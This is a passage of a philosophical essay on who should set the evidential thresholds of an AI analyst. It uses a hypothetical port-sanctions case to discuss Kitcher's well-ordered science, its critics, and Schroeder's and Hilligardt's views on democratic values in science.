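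The port case differs from the flood case in two ways. First, the port's residents have no vote in the client's state. Their own government could protest for them, but it doesn't know about the threshold either. Second, even the ministry's own voters can't judge the threshold, because they can't see it. They may learn that the ministry imposed sanctions, and perhaps years later that the suspicions about the port were wrong. But without learning that the ministry acted on a probability of 0.40, they can't tell whether it made an honest mistake or set the threshold recklessly low.

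Legislators with security clearance could inspect the analyst's records on the voters' behalf. This would be an improvement if they learned about the choices that matter to them, such as the treatment of the informant, and could act on what they learned. But disclosure to the client would still not have been enough, because the information had to reach somebody outside the ministry. Inspection would also do little for the residents unless the legislators chose to give weight to foreign jobs.

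Disclosure to the client can still help the residents. An official who reads that the port is probably innocent, and that the people who work there would want a probability of 0.75 before anyone acted, can't later claim that she wasn't told. If the ministry can't delete the record, a court or an inquiry may eventually read it too.

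## What does Kitcher's well-ordered science ask for?

Disclosure doesn't require anyone to hear the objection of the people around the port. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a standard that includes them, but only in an imagined discussion. He calls science "well-ordered" when it does what representatives of every point of view would decide if they knew the relevant facts and took one another's needs seriously.

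Kitcher first set out this ideal in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), in the chapters *Organizing Inquiry* and *Well-Ordered Science*. He applied it there to which research a society funds, which methods are morally acceptable and how people use the results. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) he extended it to the standards for accepting claims, the part most relevant to evidential thresholds.

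### Why a simple vote won't do

Kitcher asks how a community should organize inquiry to promote everything its members value, including knowledge. He thinks this matters more than the question philosophers of science have mostly asked, which is how a person should reason to reach the truth. He doubts that anyone can say what is good for people without considering what they would want on reflection. So he starts from people's own preferences, in a society that already accepts democratic ideals.

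Kitcher calls the simplest way to combine preferences "vulgar democracy". Under this ideal, scientists should pursue a project only if a majority of citizens would vote for it, though a committee could try to predict the vote instead of holding it. Kitcher considers this a very bad ideal because people often choose on impulse or without knowing the options. He fears a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which quick benefits and a few fashionable topics crowd out research whose importance is harder to see.

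Kitcher's alternative resembles a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. Each member explains what they would like to do, how much they want it and why. They learn about the options and about each other, and nobody wants to insist on an outing that someone else would hate. The plan they settle on may differ from what they would have voted for before they talked.

### How the deliberation works

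For the research agenda, the 2001 book describes these steps:

1. Experts explain what each line of research could discover and why that might matter. The deliberators revise their preferences in light of this, which turns them into "tutored" preferences.
2. The deliberators tell one another what they want, how strongly and why. They treat other people's hopes as having a claim like their own, and revise their preferences again.
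3. They try to agree on a weighted list of the outcomes they want from research. If they can't, each says which lists would be fair. If everyone accepts exactly one list as fair, they adopt it. If everyone accepts several, they vote among those, and if there is no such list, they vote on all the lists that anybody considered fair.
4. Disinterested experts estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes. If the experts disagree, they record the disagreement and how much support each side has.
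5. An impartial arbitrator works out the best set of projects for each possible budget. The deliberators choose a budget and an agenda, by majority vote if necessary.

The deliberators also discuss which methods would violate somebody's rights. Once the results are in, they deliberate in a similar way about how to use them, because the research may have changed their minds about what matters.

Kitcher later called the attitude required in step 2 "mutual engagement". It requires deliberators to try to advance the wishes that the others end up with. An official who listened to the port's dockworkers but then gave their jobs no weight would not be mutually engaged with them.

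Kitcher wants institutions that reach roughly the same results as this discussion would, without holding it among a whole population. Real people are imperfect deliberators and their time is valuable, so he thinks trying to hold it would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea".

### Who takes part

In 2001 Kitcher considered limiting the deliberation to a society's own citizens, who would think only of each other. He rejected this because a rich country may owe its ability to fund research to luck or to past injustice against the people it would ignore. He also rejected including all of humanity, because he thought people who shared no democratic ideals could not deliberate together. He preferred to have only citizens deliberate, after learning what outsiders need, but admitted he had no compelling defense of this choice.

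He later changed his mind. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) summarizes the revised ideal as internationalist, including the perspectives of everyone alive and their likely descendants. If each nation may plan research for its own citizens alone, he asks, why not also give people who pay more tax more representation? He also finds it hard to imagine anyone justifying the neglect of poor countries in a forum where those countries' people were represented.

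This change lets representatives of the port's residents take part in the decision. Under the 2001 version, citizens of the ministry's country would learn about the residents' needs and then decide without them.

### Standards for accepting claims

Kitcher's 2011 book describes a "system of public knowledge" with four parts, which Irzık and Kurtulmus set out in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*. "Inquiry" covers the research agenda, and "submission" covers who may report findings and what ethical rules they must follow. "Certification" covers the standards for accepting findings as public knowledge, and "transmission" covers people's access to that knowledge and its uses. Kitcher wants all four to match what ideal deliberators would endorse.

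Kitcher's account of certification covers evidential thresholds. He calls a method reliable if its conclusions are "true enough, at a frequency that is high enough". Ideal deliberators and scientists would jointly decide what counts as enough, considering the consequences of the research. Their decision would set a range of reasonable levels, and actual standards would have to fall within it. In a review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, Brown traces the role of values here to Rudner's argument about the seriousness of mistakes.

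Both parts of Kitcher's phrase apply to the port. Whether "the port ships arms" is true enough depends on whether sealed containers that nobody opens should count. How often the analyst must be right corresponds to a threshold, since a calibrated analyst with a threshold of 0.75 should be right about more than three quarters of the claims it asserts.

Kitcher adds a condition of "ideal transparency", under which both outsiders and researchers can recognize and accept the methods used to certify claims. A secret intelligence report fails this condition. Kitcher's standards are meant for public knowledge, so applying them to a secret report stretches his account. But officials who impose sanctions because of a claim treat it much like an established fact, and the residents lose their jobs whether or not the claim is public knowledge.

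The research agenda matters too, because it determines what evidence and tools exist. Kitcher describes a "Nonrepresentational Ratchet", in which early neglect of a group can perpetuate itself. In his example, which he says may not be accurate, women would have preferred a contraceptive pill for men, but researchers developed one for women. Because the female pill had a head start, it is cheaper and safer than any new male pill, so women may keep choosing it even though they would prefer a male pill if it were as cheap and safe. Something similar could happen with AI analysts. If the first government clients test only for missed shipments, developers will become good at catching them, and an analyst that is equally good at sparing innocent ports will look expensive.

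One passage in the 2013 paper seems to favor the client. Kitcher writes that the deliberators must consider how close to the truth an answer has to be for the people who would benefit from having it. This standard suits a farmer who relies on a weather forecast better than a ministry whose errors mostly harm other people. But Kitcher also says that the plan of research should slight nobody's interests, so he can't consistently let the ministry's needs alone set the threshold.

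### Broad, cognitive and probative values

Kitcher divides values into three levels. As Brown explains, broad values are ultimate goals and moral or political commitments. Cognitive values are commitments to seeking particular kinds of knowledge, and probative values determine which specific problems to solve and what counts as solving them.

An evidential threshold is a probative value. The ministry's broad aim of stopping a war leads it to care more about arms routes than about the local economy. That priority is a cognitive value, and it leads the ministry to accept accusations at a probability of 0.20. The threshold can also affect the other values. If reports at that threshold keep accusing innocent ports, officials may start to care more about the people who live near them.

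The distinction helps because two people can defend the same threshold with very different broad values. Kitcher tests broad values by "ideal endorsement", that is, by whether all humans, present and future, would endorse them in a mutually engaged conversation aimed at giving everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. An official who defends 0.20 by saying that foreigners' jobs don't matter fails this test, while one who defends it by saying that the arms would kill thousands of people might pass.

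Kitcher uses the same reasoning against opponents of Darwin. He thinks their different values give them a principled way to reject biologists' standards of evidence, so accusing them of bad science isn't enough. Their mistake, in his view, is holding broad values that could not survive a mutually engaged conversation. This diagnosis is controversial, and it shows how heavily he relies on the ideal conversation to rule out values.

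### Deliberating about the port

Ideal deliberators choosing a threshold for accusations against ports would have to know what sanctions do to a port town, whom the smuggled arms would kill, and whether inspectors could catch a missed shipment later. They would also need to know how often the analyst's estimates are right. Some of this knowledge would have to come from the residents. A crane operator, for example, may know which company's containers nobody opens. Irzık and Kurtulmus complain that one-way tutoring by experts "smacks of indoctrination", and point out that lay people sometimes know things the experts don't.

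The deliberators would then have to decide how much each group's losses count. Let w be the weight of one unit of the residents' losses, measured in the ministry's units. With the ministry's losses of 1 and 4 and the residents' losses of 3 and 1, a false alarm costs 1 + 3w altogether and a miss costs 4 + w, which gives

threshold = (1 + 3w) / (5 + 4w)

| Weight of the residents' losses (w) | Threshold | Result at a probability of 0.40 |
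|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Assert |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | Assert |
| 1 | 0.44 | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.54 | Withhold |

The result changes when w is about 0.71, so the analyst withholds the claim whether w is 1 or 2. Deliberators who disagree about which of those two values to use don't need to settle the disagreement in this case.

Including everyone's perspective won't always help the residents, because the people whom the arms would kill also have representatives. Suppose these people would lose 6 from a miss and nothing from a false alarm. If w is 1 and their losses count at the same rate, the total loss is 4 from a false alarm and 11 from a miss. The threshold falls to about 0.27, and the analyst asserts the claim. If the ministry's figure of 4 already reflected concern for these people, the sum would count their losses twice, and the deliberators would have to separate those losses from the ministry's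 own.

The deliberators may not agree on one threshold even after listening to each other. Suppose the ministry's side would accept any threshold up to 0.45 as fair, and the residents' side any threshold from 0.35 upward. Under Kitcher's fallback rule, they would vote on the thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45, and that vote would decide whether a claim at 0.40 goes into the report. The residents of one port would have a tiny share of the votes. Most voters would have little at stake, which might help them judge fairly, but the residents would depend on those voters having taken their needs seriously.

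Requiring unanimity would give the residents a veto, but would favor whoever has the strictest standards. Kitcher discusses a similar rule for scientists, under which a community accepts a result only if every member thinks the evidence is good enough. In a community with varied beliefs, such a rule can block every study of a drug, whether the drug would bring enormous benefits or only relieve a minor discomfort. He concludes that no general answer exists to how people should weigh gaining information against avoiding error. His deliberators would therefore probably want different thresholds for different questions.

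### Why should an imaginary decision count?

In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) doubts that any good argument for democracy supports Kitcher's ideal. In 2001 Kitcher relied on the fact that societies like his own already accept democratic ideals. Keren replies that everyone also values truth, but Kitcher denies that this makes truth the goal of science. People can value democracy without thinking that every decision should follow a democratic procedure.

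Some people defend democracy because taking part in it makes people better citizens, but nobody takes part in an imaginary deliberation. Others defend it because democratic decisions tend to be better. An ideal deliberation might produce better decisions still, but Keren points out that people are not very good at predicting what it would choose. If officials could get the benefits of democracy just by imagining a deliberation, there would be a strong argument against holding real elections.

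Keren thinks arguments from equality also fail, though they look more promising. Equal rights include property rights, so people may spend their own money on research that ideal deliberators wouldn't choose. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, would give more say to the people a decision affects most. Keren uses this to argue that scientists should have more say over purely theoretical questions. In the port case, the same reasoning would give more say to the residents and the likely victims of the war, who have more at stake than most of humanity.

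Kitcher's later defense rests on his theory of ethics, which bases moral conclusions on ideal conversation. Keren replies that the participants in that conversation might endorse a principle that gives the decision to someone else. They could decide, for example, that legislatures should set minimum thresholds for sanctions, and the right threshold would then be whatever the legislature chose.

Keren focuses on the research agenda but says that a similar argument seems to apply to accepting theories. The objection is a good one, and Kitcher had conceded part of it in his 2001 book, where he wrote that it would be folly to pretend he had given convincing reasons for preferring his proposal to similar ones. Keren would keep ideal deliberation as a check on people's judgment. If ideal deliberators would reject a threshold, the officials who set it may have overlooked somebody's interests.

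### Can anyone know what the deliberators would decide?

Even this modest use requires knowing something about the outcome. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that nobody can know it, at least for the research agenda. He distinguishes ideals that consist of a procedure from ideals that consist of an answer. Someone who thinks the winner of a fair election should govern has a procedure as an ideal, and holding the election gives the answer. Kitcher's ideal consists of an answer, because he wants institutions to match the deliberators' decision, whatever method the institutions use. They can't aim for that decision if nobody can identify it.

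John Rawls also used an imaginary choice, in his case to derive principles of justice, but he made the choice far simpler. His deliberators don't know who they are, want the same basic goods and pick from a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute whether he predicted their choice correctly. Kitcher's deliberators represent all of humanity, want different things and have to draw up an entire program of research.

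Other critics had already complained that the ideal was too remote to guide policy. Kitcher replied that they were confusing an ideal with the means of approaching it, and that people who try to improve things without knowing where they want to go are leaping in the dark. As an example of the guidance his ideal offers, he said that ideal deliberators would fund research on each disease in proportion to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases, leaving aside how easy it is to make progress. He reports that national budgets underfund many diseases of the world's poor by a factor of 100 or more.

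Larroulet Philippi replies that his objection is about what the goal should be, not how to reach it. He argues that nothing in the ideal shows that the deliberators would choose Kitcher's rule for diseases. They might instead give priority to the worst-off patients, or put equal effort into every disease. He also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognize less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like.

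He seems right about the research agenda as a whole. Setting a threshold for one kind of accusation is a much smaller problem, since the answer is a single number and often only needs to be placed above or below the analyst's estimate. Larroulet Philippi himself notes that on simpler matters, such as rules for animal experiments, Kitcher sometimes seems to treat the procedure as the ideal. But even the threshold depends on w, and nobody knows what value ideal deliberators would give it.

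An AI analyst that can't convene the deliberators therefore can't derive its threshold from the ideal. It can rule out a weight of zero for the residents, because no deliberator who took their needs seriously would accept that. It can also report that the verdict changes at a weight of about 0.71. This would focus an argument that might otherwise be vague, but somebody still has to decide whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

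In a review titled *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, Richardson asks whether one of Kitcher's appeals to ideal deliberation is just an elaborate way of calling certain points obviously important. The suspicion has some force here, since we can see that the residents' jobs should count for something without imagining an ideal deliberation. An official could also abuse the ideal by claiming that properly informed deliberators would have agreed with him. Brown thinks Kitcher would let elites decide if they come close to the ideal result, whereas the philosopher John Dewey would have wanted real public engagement even if it led to a different result.

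Another difficulty is that companies build the leading AI models. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's ideal is a limited guide to research because he takes too little account of how commercial science has changed it.

### Trust without shared values

Irzık and Kurtulmus accept much of this criticism and ask what actual people would need in order to trust scientists with good reason. They distinguish "basic" from "enhanced" trust. Basic trust in a finding is warranted if the scientists report it honestly, the research is reliable, and the person trusting it has good reasons to believe both. Enhanced trust also requires the scientists to weigh errors as that person would, and the person to have good reasons to think they do. This extra requirement applies only when public welfare is at stake, so it doesn't apply to research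 on star formation, for example.

They explain the difference with three people who advise an investor to put all her money into a new company. The first knows nothing about investing, so she should ignore him. The second is competent but enjoys risk more than she does, so she should invest only some of her money. She can follow the third adviser's recommendation in full, because he is competent and as cautious as she is.

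Kitcher's ideal transparency would require the public to understand and accept all the methods behind scientific claims, but he admits nobody can know them all. Irzık and Kurtulmus let people rely on indirect evidence instead, such as scientists' qualifications, conflicts of interest, past misconduct and willingness to answer criticism.

Irzık and Kurtulmus also doubt that scientists and the public can always agree on how to weigh errors. Their example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health officials have to consider the whole population, while parents think mainly of their own child, whom other children's vaccinations may already protect. So parents may demand more evidence that the vaccine is safe than officials do. Irzık and Kurtulmus admit they have no data on how parents actually ranked the risks. But if the two groups did disagree, Kitcher's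 conditions would rule out warranted trust altogether, even though parents could still have basic trust that the research was sound.

Basic trust can affect what people do even when it doesn't fully persuade them. A parent with only basic trust might leave his own child unvaccinated but would support vaccination if he were responsible for public health. Similarly, if the port's residents had good reason to think the analyst's estimate of 0.40 was honest and calibrated, they could believe it and still object to the sanctions. They would have no reason for enhanced trust while the ministry applied its own ratio of 4 to 1.

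Irzık and Kurtulmus suggest that a diverse scientific community can help with enhanced trust, because people can reasonably expect it to consider a wider range of values. But its members also need influence. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Several African American medical professionals took part in the study, but they had very little power. If a ministry hired someone from the port to help oversee its AI analyst, that would give the residents little reason for trust unless she could change the threshold.

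## Does democracy require thresholds to follow the public's values?

Kitcher asked what imaginary deliberators would choose. Other philosophers want analysts to use the values that real citizens hold, and they think democracy requires it. Their argument is short:

1. Some choices in an analysis, such as the choice of an evidential threshold, depend on values and steer policy.
2. In a democracy, the public has a right to make the value choices that steer policy.
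3. So analysts should make those choices with the public's values.

The port case supports the first premise. Because the ministry considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, the report includes the accusation, and sanctions will probably follow. The second premise resembles the ministry's own argument for setting thresholds, but extends it from the minister to the people he answers to.

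The same concern for democracy has also supported the value-free ideal. According to Hicks's *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), the ideal let supporters of expert agencies treat the agencies' decisions as science, separate from the emotional business of politics. Hicks also sets out an argument for the ideal, one that Greg Lusk examined in 2021. The argument is that nobody's social or ethical values should have undue influence on decisions that a democratic state enforces, and that values in the evidence for such decisions do have undue influence, so analysts should keep them out. Lusk rejects the second claim, arguing that if citizens settle on acceptable values by deliberating, an analyst who uses those values gives nobody undue influence.

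A strict standard of evidence can be as controversial as any social value. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency briefly had a formal rule excluding studies without open data, which it defended as a way to make the science more reliable and reduce false positives. Hicks reports that the rule drew around a million public comments, most of them sharply negative. Many commenters objected that it would delay protections for health and the environment. An analyst that omits every claim below 0.95 in the name of rigor takes sides in the same way.

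### Where the values come from

In a 2015 paper on climate models, Kristen Intemann argued that a value judgment is legitimate when it promotes democratically endorsed aims for the research. On her view, nobody has to ask citizens about thresholds. The port analyst would choose the threshold that best served the legislature's aims for the embargo. This works well if the legislature had one clear aim, but it may have wanted both to keep weapons out of a war and to protect honest trade.

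Lusk would get the values from citizens who have deliberated together. Schroeder allows several sources, including deliberation, a referendum and opinion surveys, and treats the choice of the right one for a given question as a matter for political philosophy.

Elliott's condition of representativeness is looser, since it requires following society's priorities only where ethical principles are unsettled. He admits that polarization leaves few values with wide support, and that people later came to think many values that were once widely accepted were wrong. He still thinks society's values are a good place to start, because ethical theories often conflict or give no clear answer about a particular choice.

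Philosophers also disagree about whether some values should be fixed before anyone deliberates. As Elliott reports, Kristina Rolin thinks it is enough for a properly organized scientific community to scrutinize value judgments. Intemann replies that such scrutiny doesn't do enough to exclude bad values, and that scientists should endorse some social values whatever deliberation produces.

### Headline results and alternative analyses

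Schroeder has described in the most detail how a scientist would use the public's values. The scientist would base the headline results on them, meaning those in the abstract, the executive summary or the first pages of the analysis. The scientist could then add analyses based on other values, such as the scientist's own or the sponsoring agency's, perhaps in an appendix, as long as they were clearly marked as alternatives.

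Because the ministry is the sponsoring agency, that last suggestion would move its ratio of 4 to 1 to the appendix of the port report, unless the ministry could show that the ratio represented the public's values. Winning an election is some evidence of that, but voters rarely choose a government for its views on false alarms.

The public's raw opinions may also need correcting. Schroeder uses "laundering" to mean cleaning up values that are crude or rest on factual errors, and "filtering" to mean removing values that are politically illegitimate, such as racist ones.

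Suppose a survey in the ministry's country finds that people think a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. That gives a threshold of 0.33, so the analyst would assert the claim at a probability of 0.40. But the respondents assumed that every shipment the analyst misses will reach the war. If inspectors elsewhere stop half of these shipments before they do any harm, the expected loss from a miss is half as large. Once laundering corrects the respondents' assumption, the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 0.50, and the analyst leaves the claim out of the headline.

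| Part of the report | Whose values | Threshold | Result at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | The public's, after laundering | 0.50 | Withhold |
| Marked alternative | Ministry's | 0.20 | Assert |
| Marked alternative | Port residents' | 0.75 | Withhold |

Filtering would matter if respondents had rated the harm of a false accusation at 3 for ports whose workers shared their ethnicity but at 1 for other ports. The analyst would have to remove that discount before calculating anything.

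Schroeder prefers this system to one in which each reader looks for scientists who share her values, which would take a lot of time and training. The two sides of a political argument might also end up with their own bodies of science, and each could dismiss the other's findings as the product of different values, even though most such disagreements come from bad science. If everybody used the public's values for the headline, an environmentalist and an industrialist who both did good work should reach the same conclusion, so if their headlines differed, at least one of them would have made a mistake.

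This would be useful to a government that bought AI analysts from several companies. If the models used the same loss ratio and still gave different answers about the port, officials would know to look for an error or a difference in how the models interpreted the evidence. This would also make it harder for a client to choose a standard that gave the answer it wanted. Schroeder's example is the tobacco companies, which kept calling the link between smoking and lung cancer unproven. Even without a precise survey, it is clear that they demanded far more proof than the public would have.

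It would be a burden for individual scientists to find out what the public values, so Schroeder would give the job to scientific societies, at least for the most important questions. For some of these, such as how much to discount future benefits, researchers already have plenty of data. It would be harder to find out how many innocent ports people would accept being sanctioned to catch one arms route, since few have thought about it and the wording of the question could easily change their answers.

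A finding that depends on one public's values may also be less useful elsewhere. Hilligardt's *Science as Public Service* credits the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar with this point. Intelligence agencies share reports with allies, and an ally that received only the headline about the port would be relying on the values of another country's citizens. The report would therefore also have to include the probability.

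An analysis may also affect people abroad, which raises the question of which public's values should count. Schroeder leaves this for later work because he first wants to see whether the proposal succeeds within one country.

### Sally and the pesticide

People with unusual values will sometimes dislike a study's headline finding. Schroeder imagines a study based on democratic values that declares a pesticide free of health risks. Sally is extremely cautious about her health and strongly suspects that she is much more cautious than her fellow citizens. Should she accept the result?

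Suppose the evidence makes it 95 percent likely that the pesticide is harmless. Most people think that calling a harmful pesticide safe is nine times as bad as failing to call a harmless one safe, so their threshold for "safe" is 0.90 and the study reports that it is safe. Sally thinks the first error is 99 times as bad as the second, so her threshold is 0.99 and she would want more evidence.

Schroeder answers that, for policy purposes, Sally should treat the pesticide as safe and accept that the government may permit it. Her values went into the process that produced the public's values, and people in a democracy regularly have to live with outcomes they voted against. But she may reasonably ignore the result when she decides what to spray in her own garden.

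Irzık and Kurtulmus would explain this with their distinction between basic and enhanced trust, as they did for parents and vaccines. Schroeder thinks political legitimacy matters more. If Sally should accept the result for policy, it is because of where the values came from as well as the scientists' competence.

Sally is no worse off in her garden than she would be if scientists only had to disclose their value choices, because they should still explain those choices and may publish alternatives. If there are other cautious scientists, one of them may have run the analysis she wants. Schroeder concludes that science needs people with a wider range of values.

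Schroeder's answer to Sally is that she should accept the policy because her values counted in a fair process. She can also choose not to use the pesticide. Nobody asked the port's residents about their values, and no private decision would save them from sanctions. So Schroeder's answer gives them no reason to accept the finding, even if every citizen of the ministry's country had helped to choose the threshold.

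### Wolves around Yellowstone

People who are always in the minority have a more serious complaint than Sally's. Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, argues that using democratic values won't give them good reason to trust the results. They may have good reason to think that the scientists' claims are sincere and based on sound evidence. But they also need what the philosopher Matthew Bennett calls "recommendation trust", or good reason to think that the scientists' recommendations are in their interests. They don't have that reason if the recommendations rest on values opposed to theirs.

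Her main example of polarization is wolf management around Yellowstone National Park. A model of conservation that treated wildlife as a resource for hunters had justified exterminating wolves, and the park lost its last one in 1926. The government reintroduced them in 1995. Many hunters, trappers and ranchers see wolves as rivals for game and a danger to cattle. Researchers and wolf-watchers think each wolf deserves protection and respect, and wolf-watching has become a business worth more than $82 million a year.

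In April 2021 Montana's legislature ordered the state to reduce its wolf population but keep enough wolves to support at least 15 breeding pairs. The state's wildlife commission took that minimum to be about 150 wolves, and it allowed neck snares, bait and, on private land, night hunting. Yellowstone's wolves were used to people and didn't know where the park's boundary was, so they died in disproportionate numbers in the next hunting season.

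Le Bihan argues that the science behind these decisions also reflected hunters' values. The state's models arguably overestimated the number of wolves and underestimated the effect of hunting. They also treated wolves as interchangeable, so the death of a pack's leader counted the same as the death of a sickly, low-ranking wolf. Yet the process was democratic. An elected governor nominated the commissioners, an elected legislature instructed them, and members of the public crowded into the hearings. The wolf-watchers still lost, and they had good reason to think that the recommendations neglected their interests.

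This case is good evidence that democratic procedures don't guarantee trust. It is weaker evidence about legitimacy, because a wolf-watcher can distrust the commission's science and still think that the losing side should obey the law. The case also isn't a fair test of Schroeder's proposal. Hunters and ranchers had lobbied to return wolf management to the states, and a commission that responds to lobbying may not represent the views Montanans would express in a careful survey. If the models did produce inaccurate wolf counts, that was an error regardless of anyone's values.

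Schroeder also partly answers the problem of polarization by suggesting that a public with two sharply opposed views may have two democratic values. The port report could then have two headlines, one that asserts the claim at a threshold of 0.20 and one that withholds it at 0.75. That would be honest, but the analyst would no longer give the single answer that made the proposal attractive, and the minister would choose whichever headline he liked.

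Le Bihan doubts that the deliberation Lusk proposes would solve the problem. Talking to experts might convince citizens that the experts know their subject without showing that they care about citizens' interests. She also cites research by Lisa van Dijk and colleagues, who found that polarized citizens regard the results of such deliberation as less legitimate than other citizens do.

There is some evidence that people judge experts by their own values rather than the majority's. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) describes research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of experts' role in policy when it didn't fit their own interests and values. If the same is true of AI analysts, many people would distrust a headline that used the majority's loss ratio. Their distrust wouldn't make it wrong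 to use the ratio, but a government shouldn't expect it to win over people who don't share the majority's values.

### The National Bison Range and extra weight

Le Bihan's example of a minority whose values a democracy ignored for a century comes from Montana's National Bison Range, where the government fenced in bison on land taken from the Flathead Reservation. The dispute was about values as well as ownership of the herd. Western conservationists wanted to preserve nature apart from human settlement, while the tribes saw people and nature as entangled and had deep historical and spiritual ties to the bison. William Hornaday, a leading founder of the range, had once displayed a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in the primate house of the Bronx Zoo. Whenever anyone later proposed that the tribes manage the range, some members of the public responded with openly racist comments.

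Schroeder has two answers to cases like this. Filtering removes racist values even if most people hold them. And because democracy rests on the equal worth of citizens, it may require giving extra weight to the values of a group that has suffered exclusion, sometimes enough that they count as much as the majority's.

In a domestic example, an AI analyst flags money transfers that may fund a banned group. Most of the people whose accounts it wrongly freezes belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Suppose that, in the same units, the majority puts the loss from a false alarm at 1 and the loss from a miss at 4, while the minority puts them at 3 and 1.

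| How the two groups count | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a miss | Threshold | Result at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.24 | Flag |
| On a par | 2 | 2.5 | 0.44 | Don't flag |

The extra weight changes the result even though neither group has changed its mind. Le Bihan objects that Schroeder hasn't said how such a scheme would work or why the majority would agree to it. Decades of conflict over affirmative action in the United States suggest that many people would resent the scheme. This is a serious practical problem, but the majority's resentment wouldn't show that counting by population is fair.

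Le Bihan also thinks filtering is harder than Schroeder suggests in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*. He observes that if a school district spends more on boys than on girls, people may disagree about whether this is sexist, but he expects them to agree more easily once they know the district's motive. Le Bihan replies that motives are hard to discover, because people seldom state a prejudice openly. For example, politicians promoted the war on drugs as being tough on crime, never as a way to disenfranchise Black communities. When prejudice looks like concern for public safety, trying to filter it out can easily look undemocratic.

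A written threshold makes some of this easier to detect. If an agency flags the minority's transfers at 0.24 and everyone else's at 0.44, an inspector can see the difference and ask for a justification without guessing at motives. But the inspector wouldn't notice a problem if the majority accepted a single low threshold for everyone because it knew the false alarms would fall on the minority.

### When a scientist may overrule the public

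Suppose the public's values are clear and a scientist finds them repugnant. Schroeder argues that disagreement alone can't justify rejecting them. Someone who lets a friend choose the restaurant may still veto the most expensive one in Los Angeles, but if he vetoes every choice he dislikes, he hasn't let the friend choose.

But a scientist studying a drug's side effects should refuse if the public wants her to believe white patients' reports of pain and question Black patients' reports. Schroeder considers three rules that might explain the difference.

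One proposal is that scientists may refuse to follow the public's values when they disagree strongly enough. But the reason to reject racist values is to protect patients, not to spare the scientist's conscience. The proposal also makes refusal optional, even though scientists have a duty to refuse in such cases.

Another proposal is that scientists should refuse to follow the public's values when the public is making a grave moral error. But scientists disagree about what counts as a grave error, so their own values would again influence the results. The gravity of an error also depends on its consequences, so an obscure laboratory might have to accept the same value judgment that a famous one had to reject, only because more people would act on the famous laboratory's findings.

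Schroeder concludes that scientists should ignore the public's values when these conflict with the foundations of democratic authority. The majority's view counts because citizens are equals, so it carries no weight when it conflicts with that equality. This rules out racist and misogynistic values. Giving little weight to the suffering of animals may be just as wrong, but it doesn't undermine democracy, so a scientist committed to democratized science would have to accept the public's view.

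Hicks defends the simpler view that odious moral beliefs are sufficient grounds for marginalizing the science of the people who hold them. This view does not require showing that each bad value is also undemocratic. However, someone still has to decide which beliefs are odious, and a developer that decided this for all its clients would gain much of the power that the democratic argument was meant to deny it.

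An AI analyst that followed Schroeder's rule would refuse to count a minority's losses as zero, but it would accept the values of a public that was merely reckless about false alarms. The rule may not protect the port's residents, because democratic authority is usually based on equality among citizens. A public that gives little weight to foreigners' jobs doesn't obviously deny that its own members are equal.

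The rule still leaves many scientists working from values they reject. In 2017 Schroeder argued in *Using Democratic Values in Science* that this places a morally significant burden on them, because they in effect have to advocate policies they strongly disagree with. A conservation biologist might have to tell the government that an ecosystem isn't threatened, under a definition she thinks is disastrous. Handing the analysis to an AI system might reduce this burden, if such systems have no convictions to violate, but it wouldn't remove it, because an official who thinks the threshold is unjust may still have to sign the report.

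### Officials whom nobody elected

Hilligardt rejects the premise that only the public or its elected representatives may judge what is in the public interest. Democracies already let unelected civil servants make such judgments when they interpret vague laws, balance conflicting goals and decide borderline cases, and people don't usually think each of these decisions needs a vote.

She takes an example from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. The United States once defined people as disabled if a medical condition made them unable to work. This excluded people who could do some work but had no realistic chance of getting a job. After criticism, Congress told officials to avoid treating unemployment as disability but to be "realistic". The vaguer rule gave officials more discretion, and in Zacka's view it produced a fairer service.

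Hilligardt's argument draws on the historian Pierre Rosanvallon and the philosopher Joseph Heath. Elections are one way to represent the public, but a majority isn't the whole public, and elected politicians tend to focus on immediate concerns. Courts represent the people by upholding principles, and central banks can resist politicians who want to print money for their own programs. A democracy works better when some of its institutions can disagree with its elected leaders. So Hilligardt would judge the legitimacy of the institution as a whole, not of each value judgment made inside it. To be legitimate, the institution must work under suitable constraints, keep to the role the democratic system gave it, and honor the principles of public service.

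Rosanvallon treats impartiality as the main principle, while Heath names efficiency, equality and liberty. Hilligardt wants officials to use such principles mainly to rule out clear injustices. Heath would have officials defer to politicians where the principles conflict in less obvious ways. Rules, professional norms and a public-service ethos then guide the everyday decisions that the principles leave open.

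One of her examples is how much evidence the UN's climate panel should require before it puts a finding in a report. Elabbar argues that a uniformly high standard can be unjust, because poorer regions have less climate data, so fewer findings about the dangers they face will meet it. He would lower the standard where fundamental interests are at stake. The port has a similar problem if the analyst requires a probability of 0.90 before it will call any port innocent. A busy port with digital records could meet that standard, while a poor one with paper forms might never meet it, even if it had never handled a weapon.

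The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli disagrees with this general approach. She thinks laws and policies lose democratic legitimacy if officials carry them out without procedures that connect their decisions to the will of the people, and she wants citizens to be able to participate in administration and contest it. Hilligardt has no objection to participation, which can give officials information they need, but she rejects the requirement that every value judgment match public opinion. She also concedes that people will dispute where principle ends and politics begins, and that officials who claim a consensus that doesn't exist could lead to technocracy.

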